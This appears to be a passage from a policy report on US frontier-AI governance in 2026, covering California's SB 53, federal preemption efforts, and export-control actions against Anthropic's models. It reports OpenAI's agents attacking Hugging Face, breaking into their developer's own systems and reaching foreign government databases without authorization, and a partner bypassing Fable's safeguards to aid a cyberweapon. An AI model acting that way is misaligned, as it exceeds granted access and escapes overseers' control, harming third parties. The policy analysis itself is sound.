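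California also has influence over OpenAI through a binding agreement. Attorney General Rob Bonta approved the company's restructuring in 2025 under terms that included security commitments and an internal committee to review each model, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarizes Politico's reporting. He has no such agreement with developers that never needed his approval.

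### Attempts to repair SB 53

On 21 August 2026, a month after announcing the attack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed. Constantin reported that OpenAI was the first major AI lab to ask for changes. OpenAI wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout development, so that models could not bypass a company's internal controls.

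OpenAI defined a serious incident narrowly, as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. This would cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face, but apparently not agents breaking into their own developer's systems, which the complaint says also happened at OpenAI. Such a break-in can be an early warning, and outsiders are less likely to discover it.

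None of these amendments had become law by late November. OpenAI made its request only ten days before the legislature's deadline for passing bills that year. Legislators did pass SB 813, which creates a framework for "independent verification organizations" to assess AI systems. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described these as "super-auditors" that could judge whether a system goes beyond minimum legal requirements. Newsom also signed AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors. Neither law closes the gap in incident reporting.

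In September Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules and appointed four outside experts to advise on the work. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes the order as reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarizes the experts' recommendations, which came out on 18 November. Under these, the state would set baseline safety standards itself, require independent testing during training as well as before release, and gain the power to order an emergency shutdown. It could also limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

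More detail is in Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026). The experts recommended that:

- developers report critical incidents within 48 hours, instead of 15 days, and report more kinds of incident
- the state license auditors, with the power to revoke a license
- officials consider choosing which auditor evaluates each company
- whistleblower protection cover contractors and former employees
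- developers disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI research

These are proposals, and legislators cannot introduce new bills until they return on 7 December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work quickly on "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority". The legislature can update SB 53, as Newsom's office said, but it hasn't in the more than four months since the attack.

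### Who would do the checking?

Better reporting rules would give California more information, and someone in the state would have to understand it. A group led by Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, studied how the state should do this in a November 2026 report, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026). *Trust but Verify* starts from the dilemma that governments may lock in rules that don't work if they regulate too early, but people may get hurt if they wait for better evidence. It recommends letting companies design their own safety practices, making them disclose the evidence, and having officials check it.

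The report calls SB 53 a "critical first step". It recommends that California build its capacity to evaluate models and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. It also stresses early choices about how to run the law, such as how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should prioritize incident reports.

So far, SB 53 has relied more on trusting developers than on verifying what they say. Officials can read what a company sends them, and the attorney general can sue, but the law gives no agency the power to inspect a developer or test its models. On this point, Americans for Responsible Innovation described the current law more accurately than *Trust but Verify*, which is more useful as a plan for what California should add.

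Expertise is also scarce. Michael Chen, one of the report's writers, now works at California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports. Another writer, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, is now at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who advised on the report, went to OpenAI. Three moves are weak evidence, but they suggest that the state and the companies it oversees hire from the same small group of people.

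When METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, used AI systems to analyze the records of the Hugging Face attack, the computing alone cost about $400,000, according to *US needs nimble approach to technological governance* (Albergotti, 2026). At that price, investigating 80 losses of control would cost $32 million, although many of them may have been simpler.

OpenAI paid METR's bill, which made the inquiry possible but also shows why the experts want the state to consider assigning auditors. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI labs because they want to keep working with them.

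California does not appear to have published how many incident reports it has received, how many people review them, or what that work costs. SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to produce an anonymized summary of incidents each year, starting in 2027. Until then, people outside government cannot tell whether companies have reported many incidents or none. The blog The Criterion AI reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta's office is building up its AI expertise, but gives no staff numbers or budget.

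### How the laws perform on the five tasks

SB 53 has done best at helping people see what developers do. Its record on the other four tasks of oversight is weak, though amendments could fix many of the faults.

| Task | California's record in 2026 | What new state law could fix | What a state can't fix alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting standards | Weak: companies write their own | Minimum standards for every framework | Standards that depend on classified information |
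| Seeing what developers do | Partial: frameworks and reports are public, but many accidents fall outside the law | Reports of dangerous incidents without injuries | Access to federal intelligence about threats |
| Verifying claims | Weak: mostly left to journalists and nonprofits | Required audits, as in Illinois from 2028 | Tests that use classified information |
| Ordering corrections | None under SB 53; one lawsuit under older laws | Emergency shutdown power | Reliable control over developers based elsewhere |
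| Responding to incidents | Weak: OpenAI announced the largest known case itself | Faster reports and a plan for acting on them | Dealing with foreign governments |

R Street, a free-market think tank, includes New York's RAISE Act in its "AI Terrible Ten" and warns of "mountains of paperwork" and "unclear reporting requirements". The complaint about unclear requirements has some support, since reasonable people can disagree about whether the deception clause covers the Hugging Face attack. The complaint about paperwork fits the year's events less well, because OpenAI didn't have to file an incident report.

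Albergotti makes the stronger objection that laws like these go out of date almost as soon as they pass. Within seven months of SB 53 taking effect, there was a major case that its definition of an incident did not cover. This is a reason to let an agency update the details, as New York does, and to keep the definitions broad.

Amending state laws can't remove the limits on state power, and access to classified information is the clearest example. To judge whether a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon, a tester may need to know which details of weapon design are secret, and the federal government controls who can see them. Some state emergency officials hold federal security clearances, but federal agencies still decide what to share, so California would depend on them for this test even if it paid for many more auditors.

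A California shutdown order would be most effective against a company with its staff and offices in the state. If a developer trained its models elsewhere, California could try to keep it from serving Californians, but might not be able to stop the training.

Some incidents also cross national borders. Bonta alleges in his complaint that OpenAI's agents gained unauthorized access to foreign government databases holding health information. California can sue the company over that, but the federal government is responsible for relations with foreign governments.

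## Can the federal government override state laws without an act of Congress?

Mostly it can't. A president can order federal agencies to challenge state AI laws, but a state can keep enforcing its law until Congress displaces it, a judge blocks it, or an agency overrides it using power granted by Congress. President Trump ordered agencies to begin such challenges on 11 December 2025. California's SB 53 took effect three weeks later anyway, and New York and Illinois later completed their own laws.

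The administration has had more success against bills that had not yet passed. In several Republican-led states, legislators dropped or weakened frontier AI bills after the White House objected.

### What Trump ordered, and what the agencies did

In Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), Trump argued that 50 sets of rules make compliance hard, especially for startups, and that some states push companies to build ideological bias into their models. He also accused states of regulating business outside their borders. He wants Congress to pass a "minimally burdensome" national standard, and in the meantime he gave his officials the following jobs.

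| Job | Who had to do it | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenge state AI laws in court | New task force in the Justice Department | Set up by 10 January 2026 | Set up on 9 January; the department joined a suit against Colorado in April |
| List "onerous" state AI laws | Commerce Department | 11 March 2026 | Missed; no list by 24 April |
| Deny some broadband money to states on the list | National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of Commerce | 11 March 2026 | Missed; states still waiting for guidance on 30 September |
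| Explain when consumer-protection law overrides state AI laws | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | 11 March 2026 | Proposed statement on 1 July |
| Consider a national disclosure standard for AI models | Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | 90 days after the Commerce list | Clock had not started by 24 April |
| Draft a proposal for Congress | White House advisers | None | Four-page framework in March |

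The delay to the Commerce list did the most damage because two other tasks depend on it. The FCC doesn't have to act until 90 days after Commerce identifies the laws (Axios, *Trump's missed AI deadlines*, 2026), and NTIA needs the list to know which states to penalize.

Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) pointed out that the order requires Commerce to list at least two kinds of law, those that make AI models alter "truthful outputs" and those that force companies to disclose information in a way that violates the Constitution. SB 53 doesn't regulate what a model tells its users, so it could only fall into the disclosure category. Early guesses about the list centered on other laws, such as Colorado's law on AI discrimination and an Illinois law on biometric data. S&P Global reported that two members of Congress, Evans and Langworthy, also named New York's RAISE Act in a letter, arguing that it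 made the state a "de facto national regulator".

### The lawsuit against Colorado

The attorney general created the task force in a Justice Department memo, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026). Its only job is to challenge state AI laws.

The department's first known case began as a lawsuit by Elon Musk's AI company xAI, which asked a federal court in Colorado on 9 April 2026 to block SB24-205, a state law due to take effect on 30 June. The law would have required companies that build or use AI systems to prevent "algorithmic discrimination", according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* (2026). Later that month the federal government asked to join the suit and filed its own complaint.

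The Justice Department argued that Colorado's law violated the Fourteenth Amendment's equal protection guarantee. It said the law required companies to prevent even unintended differences in outcomes between races or sexes, while allowing some discrimination meant to increase diversity. According to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026), this was apparently the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law since Trump's order.

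It isn't clear that the task force was responsible. The department had not answered that question when Axios published *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). In *Just months after Trump warned states not to regulate AI*, Levy (2026) reported in June that the White House had given no indication that it would go to court to enforce the order. That is hard to reconcile with the Colorado case, unless one counts only suits that the government starts itself.

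Colorado replaced the law in May with a narrower one, SB 26-189, so no court had to decide whether the state could enforce the original version. According to Levy, the new law requires companies to tell people when AI influences an important decision about them, such as one about a loan or a job. The federal suit may have contributed to the change, but Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, had also pressed for a weaker law.

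xAI has also sued over Minnesota's ban on nude deepfakes, according to Truthout's *Trump's FTC Is Threatening to Punish Big Tech for Woke AI*. In late December 2025 the company had sued California over AB 2013, a law on disclosing AI training data. None of these three cases tests a frontier safety law. The Justice Department's argument in Colorado wouldn't help much against SB 53 either, since California's law has nothing to do with how AI systems treat people of different races or sexes.

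### Why an executive order can't cancel a state law

Under the Constitution, four kinds of federal law override state law: the Constitution itself, treaties, acts of Congress, and regulations that those acts authorize agencies to make. An executive order, by contrast, is an instruction from the president to people who work for him. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Harry Truman from taking over steel mills by executive order during the Korean War, because neither the Constitution nor any statute let him do it. The text of Trump's order includes a similar limit, requiring agencies to carry it out "consistent with applicable law".

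JD Supra's *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* describes three steps from the order to a blocked state law: Commerce refers the law to the task force, the Justice Department sues, and a court grants an injunction. The referral isn't required, however. The order lets the task force challenge laws that Commerce hasn't listed, and the department joined the Colorado case without a list. The department does still need a court to block a law.

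One thing a judge would look for is preemption, which comes in a few forms.

In express preemption, the simplest kind, Congress passes a statute that bars states from regulating something. Congress has not done this for frontier AI. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI rules from a budget bill, according to Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026).

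Courts may also find that federal regulation of a subject is so complete that it leaves no room for state rules, which lawyers call field preemption. Nuclear safety is the standard example. A federal commission licenses and inspects reactors, and states can't add their own rules on radiation hazards. Field preemption would be hard to argue for frontier AI, because Congress has never passed a dedicated safety statute and Trump withdrew the main reporting requirement.

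Conflict preemption applies when a company can't obey both the federal and the state law, or when the state law gets in the way of Congress's goals. The FTC has tried arguing for conflict preemption.

### The FTC's theory

Congress has banned "unfair or deceptive" business practices since the 1930s, and the FTC enforces that ban. In a proposed policy statement released after a 2–0 vote, the FTC (2026) argues that customers expect accurate answers from an AI system. A company that distorted those answers to comply with a state law would therefore deceive its customers, so the state law would conflict with the federal ban. The FTC concludes that such a law is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a ...". The public could comment on the proposal until 31 July.

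The FTC's main example was Colorado's AI law, although the state had already replaced it. According to Tech Policy Press's *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, the deadline had passed so quietly that some observers thought the FTC had dropped the idea once Colorado replaced the law. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) interprets the statement as suggesting that federal law may preempt even the narrower replacement.

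Several critics doubt that the commission has this power. Jung (2026) of TechFreedom, a technology policy group, made that case in *The FTC's AI Preemption Authority is Limited* months before the statement came out. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, told the commission that a company does not deceive anyone by obeying a state law that protects consumers (EPIC (2026)). Miller and Whitford (2026), in *US FTC proposal to preempt state AI laws raises First Amendment concerns*, found that some supporters of federal preemption also worried about free speech or thought the statement might not work in practice.

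The critics probably have the better argument. A policy statement explains how an agency reads a statute, but since 2024 the Supreme Court has required judges to interpret unclear statutes themselves rather than defer to an agency. Even if a court accepted the theory, it would barely affect SB 53, because the California law does not dictate what models should answer. It requires developers to describe their safety practices and forbids them to mislead the public about catastrophic risk, which is consistent with a federal ban on deception.

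The FCC's assignment threatens state laws more directly, at least in theory. Trump asked the commission to consider a national "reporting and disclosure standard" for AI models that would override conflicting state laws, and SB 53 mostly requires reporting and disclosure. A valid standard could displace large parts of all three frontier laws.

An FCC rule can validly override state law only if the commission has authority over the subject. Congress created the FCC to regulate communications such as telephone service, radio and satellite links, and hasn't clearly given it power over how companies train and test AI models. A federal appeals court in Washington considered a similar question in Mozilla v. FCC in 2019. The commission had repealed its net neutrality rules, which required internet providers to treat all traffic alike, and had tried to stop states from writing their own. The court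 refused to let it impose a blanket ban on state rules in an area where it lacked the authority to regulate. To displace SB 53, the FCC would therefore first have to persuade judges that its statute covers frontier models.

### Does SB 53 regulate business in other states?

The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between the states. Courts infer from this that a state may not, on its own, favor its businesses over those from elsewhere or put a burden on interstate trade that clearly outweighs the local benefits. This doctrine, called the dormant commerce clause, is attractive to an administration that has no federal statute to override state laws, because it applies without one.

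In the leading recent case, National Pork Producers Council v. Ross (2023), the Supreme Court let stand a voter-approved California ban on selling pork from the offspring of sows kept in very small pens. California buys nearly all its pork from other states, so farmers elsewhere would have to rebuild their barns or lose the market. All nine justices rejected the idea that a state law is almost automatically invalid because it changes how businesses behave in other states. But they disagreed about how to weigh a law's burdens against its benefits, and the producers lost by only 5 votes to 4, so that question is less settled.

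SB 53 looks safer from a legal challenge than the pork law. It imposes the same duties on a developer in Texas as on one in San Francisco, and many of the leading developers are Californian. Complying mostly means writing and publishing documents, which costs less than rebuilding barns. The pork case also weakened the objection that a single state is regulating the whole country, because the failed challenge to the pork law centered on California's influence over farmers in other states.

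Some of the changes that Newsom's experts recommended in November would be easier to challenge in court. If California gained an emergency shutdown power and used it to stop a training run in a Texas data center, for a model that nobody in California could yet use, it would be directly controlling conduct in Texas. In the pork case, California had only set terms for sales within the state. A shutdown power limited to services offered to Californians would carry less legal risk.

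### Can a state make developers publish their risk assessments?

The First Amendment protects people and companies from being forced to speak as well as from being censored. A claim that SB 53 compels speech seems to be the strongest constitutional claim against it.

Courts treat compelled speech in roughly two ways. A state can usually require a business to give customers "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about its product, as long as the duty is reasonable and not too burdensome. The main precedent is Zauderer, a 1985 Supreme Court case about a lawyer who advertised that clients would owe no fees if they lost but left out that they might owe court costs. A state normally needs a very strong reason and a narrow law to make a company express an opinion on a disputed subject.

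California recently lost a case of the second kind, X Corp. v. Bonta (2024), over a state law requiring large social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The federal appeals court that covers California found that those parts of the law probably violated the First Amendment because they made companies take positions on controversial political questions.

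A developer could say much the same about SB 53. Whether a model poses a catastrophic risk is hotly disputed, and the law requires even a company that thinks these dangers are imaginary to publish its own assessment of them.

California could answer that SB 53 concerns product safety rather than political speech. Much of the information it requires is factual, such as which tests a developer ran, what they found and whether outside evaluators took part. The state also doesn't set the thresholds at which a risk becomes unacceptable, so a skeptical developer could publish a framework that explains its skepticism. These are good answers, but X Corp. could have made a similar argument, that it was only describing its own policies.

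A judge might rule differently on each duty, for example by striking down the duty to publish risk assessments but upholding the duty to report incidents, which resembles the accident reporting that governments require in many industries. Officials would still receive incident reports, their best source of information, but the public would lose its own best source, the published assessments.

Someone would also have to sue. OpenAI has asked California to strengthen SB 53, and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill, so neither is an obvious plaintiff. xAI may be more willing, since it has already sued at least three states over AI laws, including California's law on training data disclosure.

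### Conditions on broadband money

The federal government can often get states to adopt policies it can't impose directly by attaching conditions to federal money. In the 1980s Congress withheld five percent of highway money from states that refused to set a drinking age of 21. The Supreme Court approved this in South Dakota v. Dole (1987), but said that such conditions must be clear, relate to the purpose of the money, and leave states a real choice. In 2012 the court found that Congress had left states no real choice by threatening to withhold all their Medicaid funds, which came to more than a tenth of an average state's budget.

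Congress's control of federal spending also limits the president. In 2018, the appeals court that later decided X Corp. ruled that Trump needed authority from Congress to withhold federal grants from cities over their immigration policies.

The money at issue comes from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program, or BEAD, which Congress created in 2021 to bring fast internet to places without it. NTIA expected $21 billion of the program's $42.45 billion to remain after it approved every state's building plan, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round* (2026). Trump's order targets non-deployment funds, the money states hope to spend on things other than building networks. States with laws on the Commerce list would get none of these funds, "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law".

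NTIA has yet to show how this would work. On 3 September it put some of the leftover money into another round of building and postponed guidance on everything else, including which states are ineligible. The agency told Broadband Breakfast that it first wants to know the cost of the new round (*More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says*, 2026). That round could take up to 277 days, into June 2027. Michael Santorelli of New York Law School estimated that it would cost $5.6 billion to $9.3 billion. If he is right, the administration would have between $12 billion and $15 billion left to bargain with.

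Keith (2026), in *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*, reported on 30 September that three Democratic senators, two Republicans (Susan Collins and Bill Cassidy) and one independent had written to Commerce Secretary Lutnick about the delay. Withholding this money would therefore annoy some of the president's own party as well as California.

If NTIA cut off California's broadband funding over SB 53, the state would have a good case. Congress didn't mention AI laws when it created the program, and a report on whether a model could help with biological weapons has little to do with rural internet cables. The White House seems to have expected this objection, because the order tells NTIA to explain how differing state AI laws threaten broadband projects and the AI services that rely on them. California would have more trouble arguing that the threat of losing the money left it no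 choice. Even the $1.4 billion in construction money that it accepted in November is less than half a percent of its annual budget of more than $300 billion.

Consumer advocates had urged California to refuse federal broadband (BEAD) funding, fearing that the terms would in effect nullify the state's net neutrality law, according to Neenan (2026), in *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions*. California took the money and said it still wanted to enforce the law. The dispute doesn't involve AI, but the state might do the same if a grant came with a condition on SB 53.

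Trump's order also covers grants other than broadband funding. It tells every agency to consider whether it could require states that receive its discretionary grants to sign a binding agreement not to enforce their AI laws while they receive the money. If California signed one, SB 53 would remain law, but nobody could sue for its main fines during that period because only the attorney general can do so. Each agency would still need authority from Congress to impose the condition.

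### Pressure that worked without a court

The White House can influence state legislation without winning any of these arguments, as it did in Tennessee. SB 2171, a bill from Republican State Senator Ken Yager, originally covered both large frontier models and companion chatbots. On 24 March 2026, Yager told a committee that the bill was "dear to my heart". Two weeks later, after the White House intervened, he supported an amendment that removed everything about frontier models, according to MultiState's *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws*.

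A broad Missouri bill on liability for AI harms drew warnings that the state could lose $900 million in federal broadband money. Levy reported that the White House told Utah legislators in a one-sentence memo that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill modeled on the California and New York laws, and the bill stalled. MultiState lists Nebraska and Florida among the other states where frontier AI bills stalled or changed under federal pressure.

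It is hard to know how many of these bills would have passed otherwise, since most bills fail and companies lobby against them too. The evidence is unusually direct in Florida, where House Speaker Daniel Perez cited Trump's position as a reason not to advance Governor Ron DeSantis's AI bill, which dealt largely with chatbots. Perez said the president had made clear that the federal government should be in charge.

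A threat to withhold funding can work even when withholding it might be illegal. Missouri legislators had to decide within one session whether to risk $900 million, while a court could take years to rule on whether NTIA may withhold the money. Their bill had not yet passed, so dropping it was the easiest way to avoid the risk. California, New York and Illinois had less reason to give in, because Democrats run all three.

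The administration has also chosen different targets in court and in state capitols. In court, it challenged a law on discrimination. In state capitols, according to MultiState, officials focused on opposing California-style safety rules and let bills to protect children from chatbots go ahead. Frontier laws may be easier to stop before they pass than to defeat in court.

Some Republicans still support state regulation of AI despite Trump's order. DeSantis rejected leaving AI to the federal government, pointing out that it wasn't acting. Illinois passed its bill five months after the order, and no Republican in the state House voted against it. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a data privacy nonprofit, told Levy that state legislators had introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, and that Republicans were among the sponsors.

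So the pressure has slowed the spread of frontier AI laws to Republican states but has not removed the laws that already bind the largest developers. The slowdown matters because, if Tennessee and Utah had passed such laws, more Republicans in Congress would have had a law from their own state to defend.

### Do differing state rules hold companies back?

Trump's main argument against state AI laws is that complying with a patchwork of rules is costly. That concern is reasonable for AI law as a whole. States passed 145 AI-related laws in 2025, over 50 percent more than the year before, according to MultiState figures cited by S&P Global. A company that sells hiring software or a chatbot for teenagers may well face different rules in Connecticut, Colorado and Oregon, and a startup has few lawyers to keep track of them.

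The argument is much weaker for frontier safety laws. Only three states have passed them, and the three laws share most of their definitions. CSIS sees an emerging consensus around safety frameworks that also includes the bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. The revenue threshold also exempts most startups from most of the duties, and Trump mentions startups in particular.

Some support for these laws also comes from outside their usual backers, including the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank that generally favors free markets. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), AEI's October comparison of the three laws, calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow.

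State laws could still become a patchwork. One framework can satisfy all three states today, but that would get harder if states began to judge its contents. New York legislators are considering minimum standards for frameworks, and Newsom's experts want California to set its own. If New York required a developer to run one test for biological risks and California required another, the developer could run both at extra cost. If each state licensed its own auditors, as the experts suggest for California, a developer might need a separate audit for each.

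## Has the executive branch begun to license AI models?

No law requires a license for an AI model, but in the summer of 2026 federal officials twice decided who could use a new one. In June the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw its two most powerful models. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Critics on the left and the right call this a licensing system. They have good evidence that officials can stop a release, but weaker evidence that officials follow any regular procedure.

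### From Mythos to an executive order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Mythos and gave it only to selected organizations, because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, found that Mythos could carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network with some reliability. The same attack would take people 20 hours, according to *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026). OpenAI soon had a model with similar abilities.

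The government could already test AI models through CAISI, the renamed AI Safety Institute, if developers agreed. Earlier in 2026, the Commerce Department announced new agreements with frontier developers under which CAISI tests a model before release but can't stop the developer from releasing it.

Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reports that by early May, after Mythos, the White House was considering a formal role in vetting every new model, although some officials wanted only early access, without the power to block releases. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, suggested vetting models "just like an FDA drug", which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has to approve before anyone can sell it.

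Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser on AI, and the legal scholar Kevin Frazier doubted that a president could force a company to hand over a model for testing. The obvious legal basis was the Defense Production Act, which Biden had used for his survey, but they thought no part of it fit such a requirement well. They instead proposed a voluntary test lasting two or three weeks before release.

Trump planned to sign a similar order on 21 May. The White House canceled the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some of the invited executives were already flying to Washington. David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, had phoned the president that morning. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that Sacks passed on a fear in the industry that voluntary review would become licensing. Trump signed a revised order on 2 June, with a government review of up to 30 days instead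 of the 90 in the draft.

### What Executive Order 14409 set up

The order deals mostly with defending computer networks. Its third section covers frontier models and lays out the following process.

1. Security agencies develop a classified benchmark, or standard test, of how good a model is at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects government networks, decides how well a model must do to count as a "covered frontier model".
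2. A developer may ask whether a model it is working on is covered.
3. If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to anyone else.
4. The developer and the government choose "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, to use the model early and strengthen their defenses.

The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, so the public may wait longer. Unlike the state laws, the order measures models by what they can do rather than by the number of operations used to train them. This makes planning harder, because a company can't work out in advance whether a model will exceed a secret score.

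Trump added that nothing in the section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) describes this disclaimer as new in the final version, but Frazier and Rozenshtein had already quoted it from a leaked draft.

### The letter to Anthropic

At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required a license before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own employees, could have access to Mythos 5 or a related model, Fable 5, which Anthropic had just released to the public with safeguards against misuse. The company had 90 minutes to comply, according to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), filed in a later lawsuit over government records. Anthropic couldn't reliably tell its users'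 nationalities, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Three days later, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) compared the two sides' very different accounts of the danger. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could make a cyberweapon work. The partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power. According to Sacks, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and the company refused.

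Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described a narrow trick that had exposed a few minor, previously known flaws. The company said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws, and that the government had offered only verbal evidence. Outsiders can't settle the dispute because the government hasn't published its technical findings. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told a House committee that other agencies had not formally reviewed the decision and didn't need to (S&P Global, 2026).

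On 26 June Lutnick wrote again, letting a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5. He noted that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. Fable returned the next day with stricter safeguards and passed more requests to weaker models than before.

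### How an export control can switch off a model

Under export controls, a company may need a government license to send a particular item abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce office that ran Biden's AI survey, usually publishes a list of the items it controls. It can also send a single company a private "is informed" letter, which takes effect immediately, without the public comment period a new regulation normally needs. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that Commerce has often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers.

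If a company releases controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States, the rules treat this as an export to that person's home country. If Fable is controlled technology, and if answering a user's questions counts as releasing it, Anthropic needs a license before a Canadian engineer working in Ohio on a temporary visa can log in. Anthropic doesn't need a license to serve American citizens and permanent residents, but they also lost access because the company couldn't separate them from everyone else.

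The control worked because Anthropic could block users from the computers that ran both models. Anyone can download and run an open model's weights, so Commerce could not control such a model this way once copies had spread.

### Was the letter legal?

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two provisions Commerce relied on. One, from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other allows the bureau to require a license if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The second provision is an odd basis for the rule because the rule also covered Canadians.

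It is also unclear whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. A user sends a prompt and receives an answer, while the weights stay on the company's servers. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau said that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

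Commerce could reply that access to a model can give away some of the underlying technology, because a rival can send it a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers, a method called distillation. Commerce could also reply that an answer might itself be controlled technology, for example if it contained working attack code. But that second argument supports blocking only dangerous answers. It would justify blocking every answer only if Anthropic's filters were inadequate, which the two sides disputed.

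Writing before the letter became public, Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thought there was at least a plausible legal framework for it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, written after Bloomberg published the letter, calls the legal backing "novel and uncertain". The more skeptical view seems better founded, because the letter didn't identify any controlled item that the models would help someone make or use.

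Such a letter is hard to challenge in court because the 2018 act exempts most decisions under it from the usual law on suing federal agencies. A challenger has to show that Commerce exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. Legion LegalTech, a company that used Fable and has employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its powers. A week later Commerce lifted the controls, which may have left the judge with nothing to decide.

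Anthropic has had more success in a separate case. In February and March, Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, told every federal agency to stop using its products and banned defense contractors from doing business with it. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for criticizing its views on AI (Fortune, 2026). She called the government's record "slim" in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). The government was expected to fight the ruling. The decision came about six months after the dispute began, whereas Fable was offline for less than three weeks. A developer in the same position could therefore lose a product launch long before a court decided whether the order was legal.

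### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

OpenAI had planned an open launch for GPT-5.6, but on 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter, it gave the model only to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced this as "bad news" and said the government had requested it. OpenAI called the limit a "short-term step" while it worked with officials on a repeatable process. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given the model a "green light" for broad release, and OpenAI released it to the public the next day.

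Agencies completed the voluntary framework by their deadline of 1 August. Three days later, officials presented it to companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, as Forlini (2026), in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported. The companies couldn't scan or photograph the document, so they now rely largely on memory. What the public knows of its contents comes mainly from people who spoke to reporters. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August, the framework:

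- covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national-security risks, but defines neither term clearly
- leaves out open models
- limits which employees can use a model during the government's review, and requires secure storage and detailed access logs
- divides the review among officials from several offices

Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. This makes the tests more relevant to what customers will use, but the review could miss experimental models like the ones that had broken into Hugging Face two weeks earlier.

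The order makes the benchmark classified but not the framework. In Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), a White House official said the administration was not going to "broadcast" something just because it was unclassified. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, sued for the framework's text on 1 September under the Freedom of Information Act.

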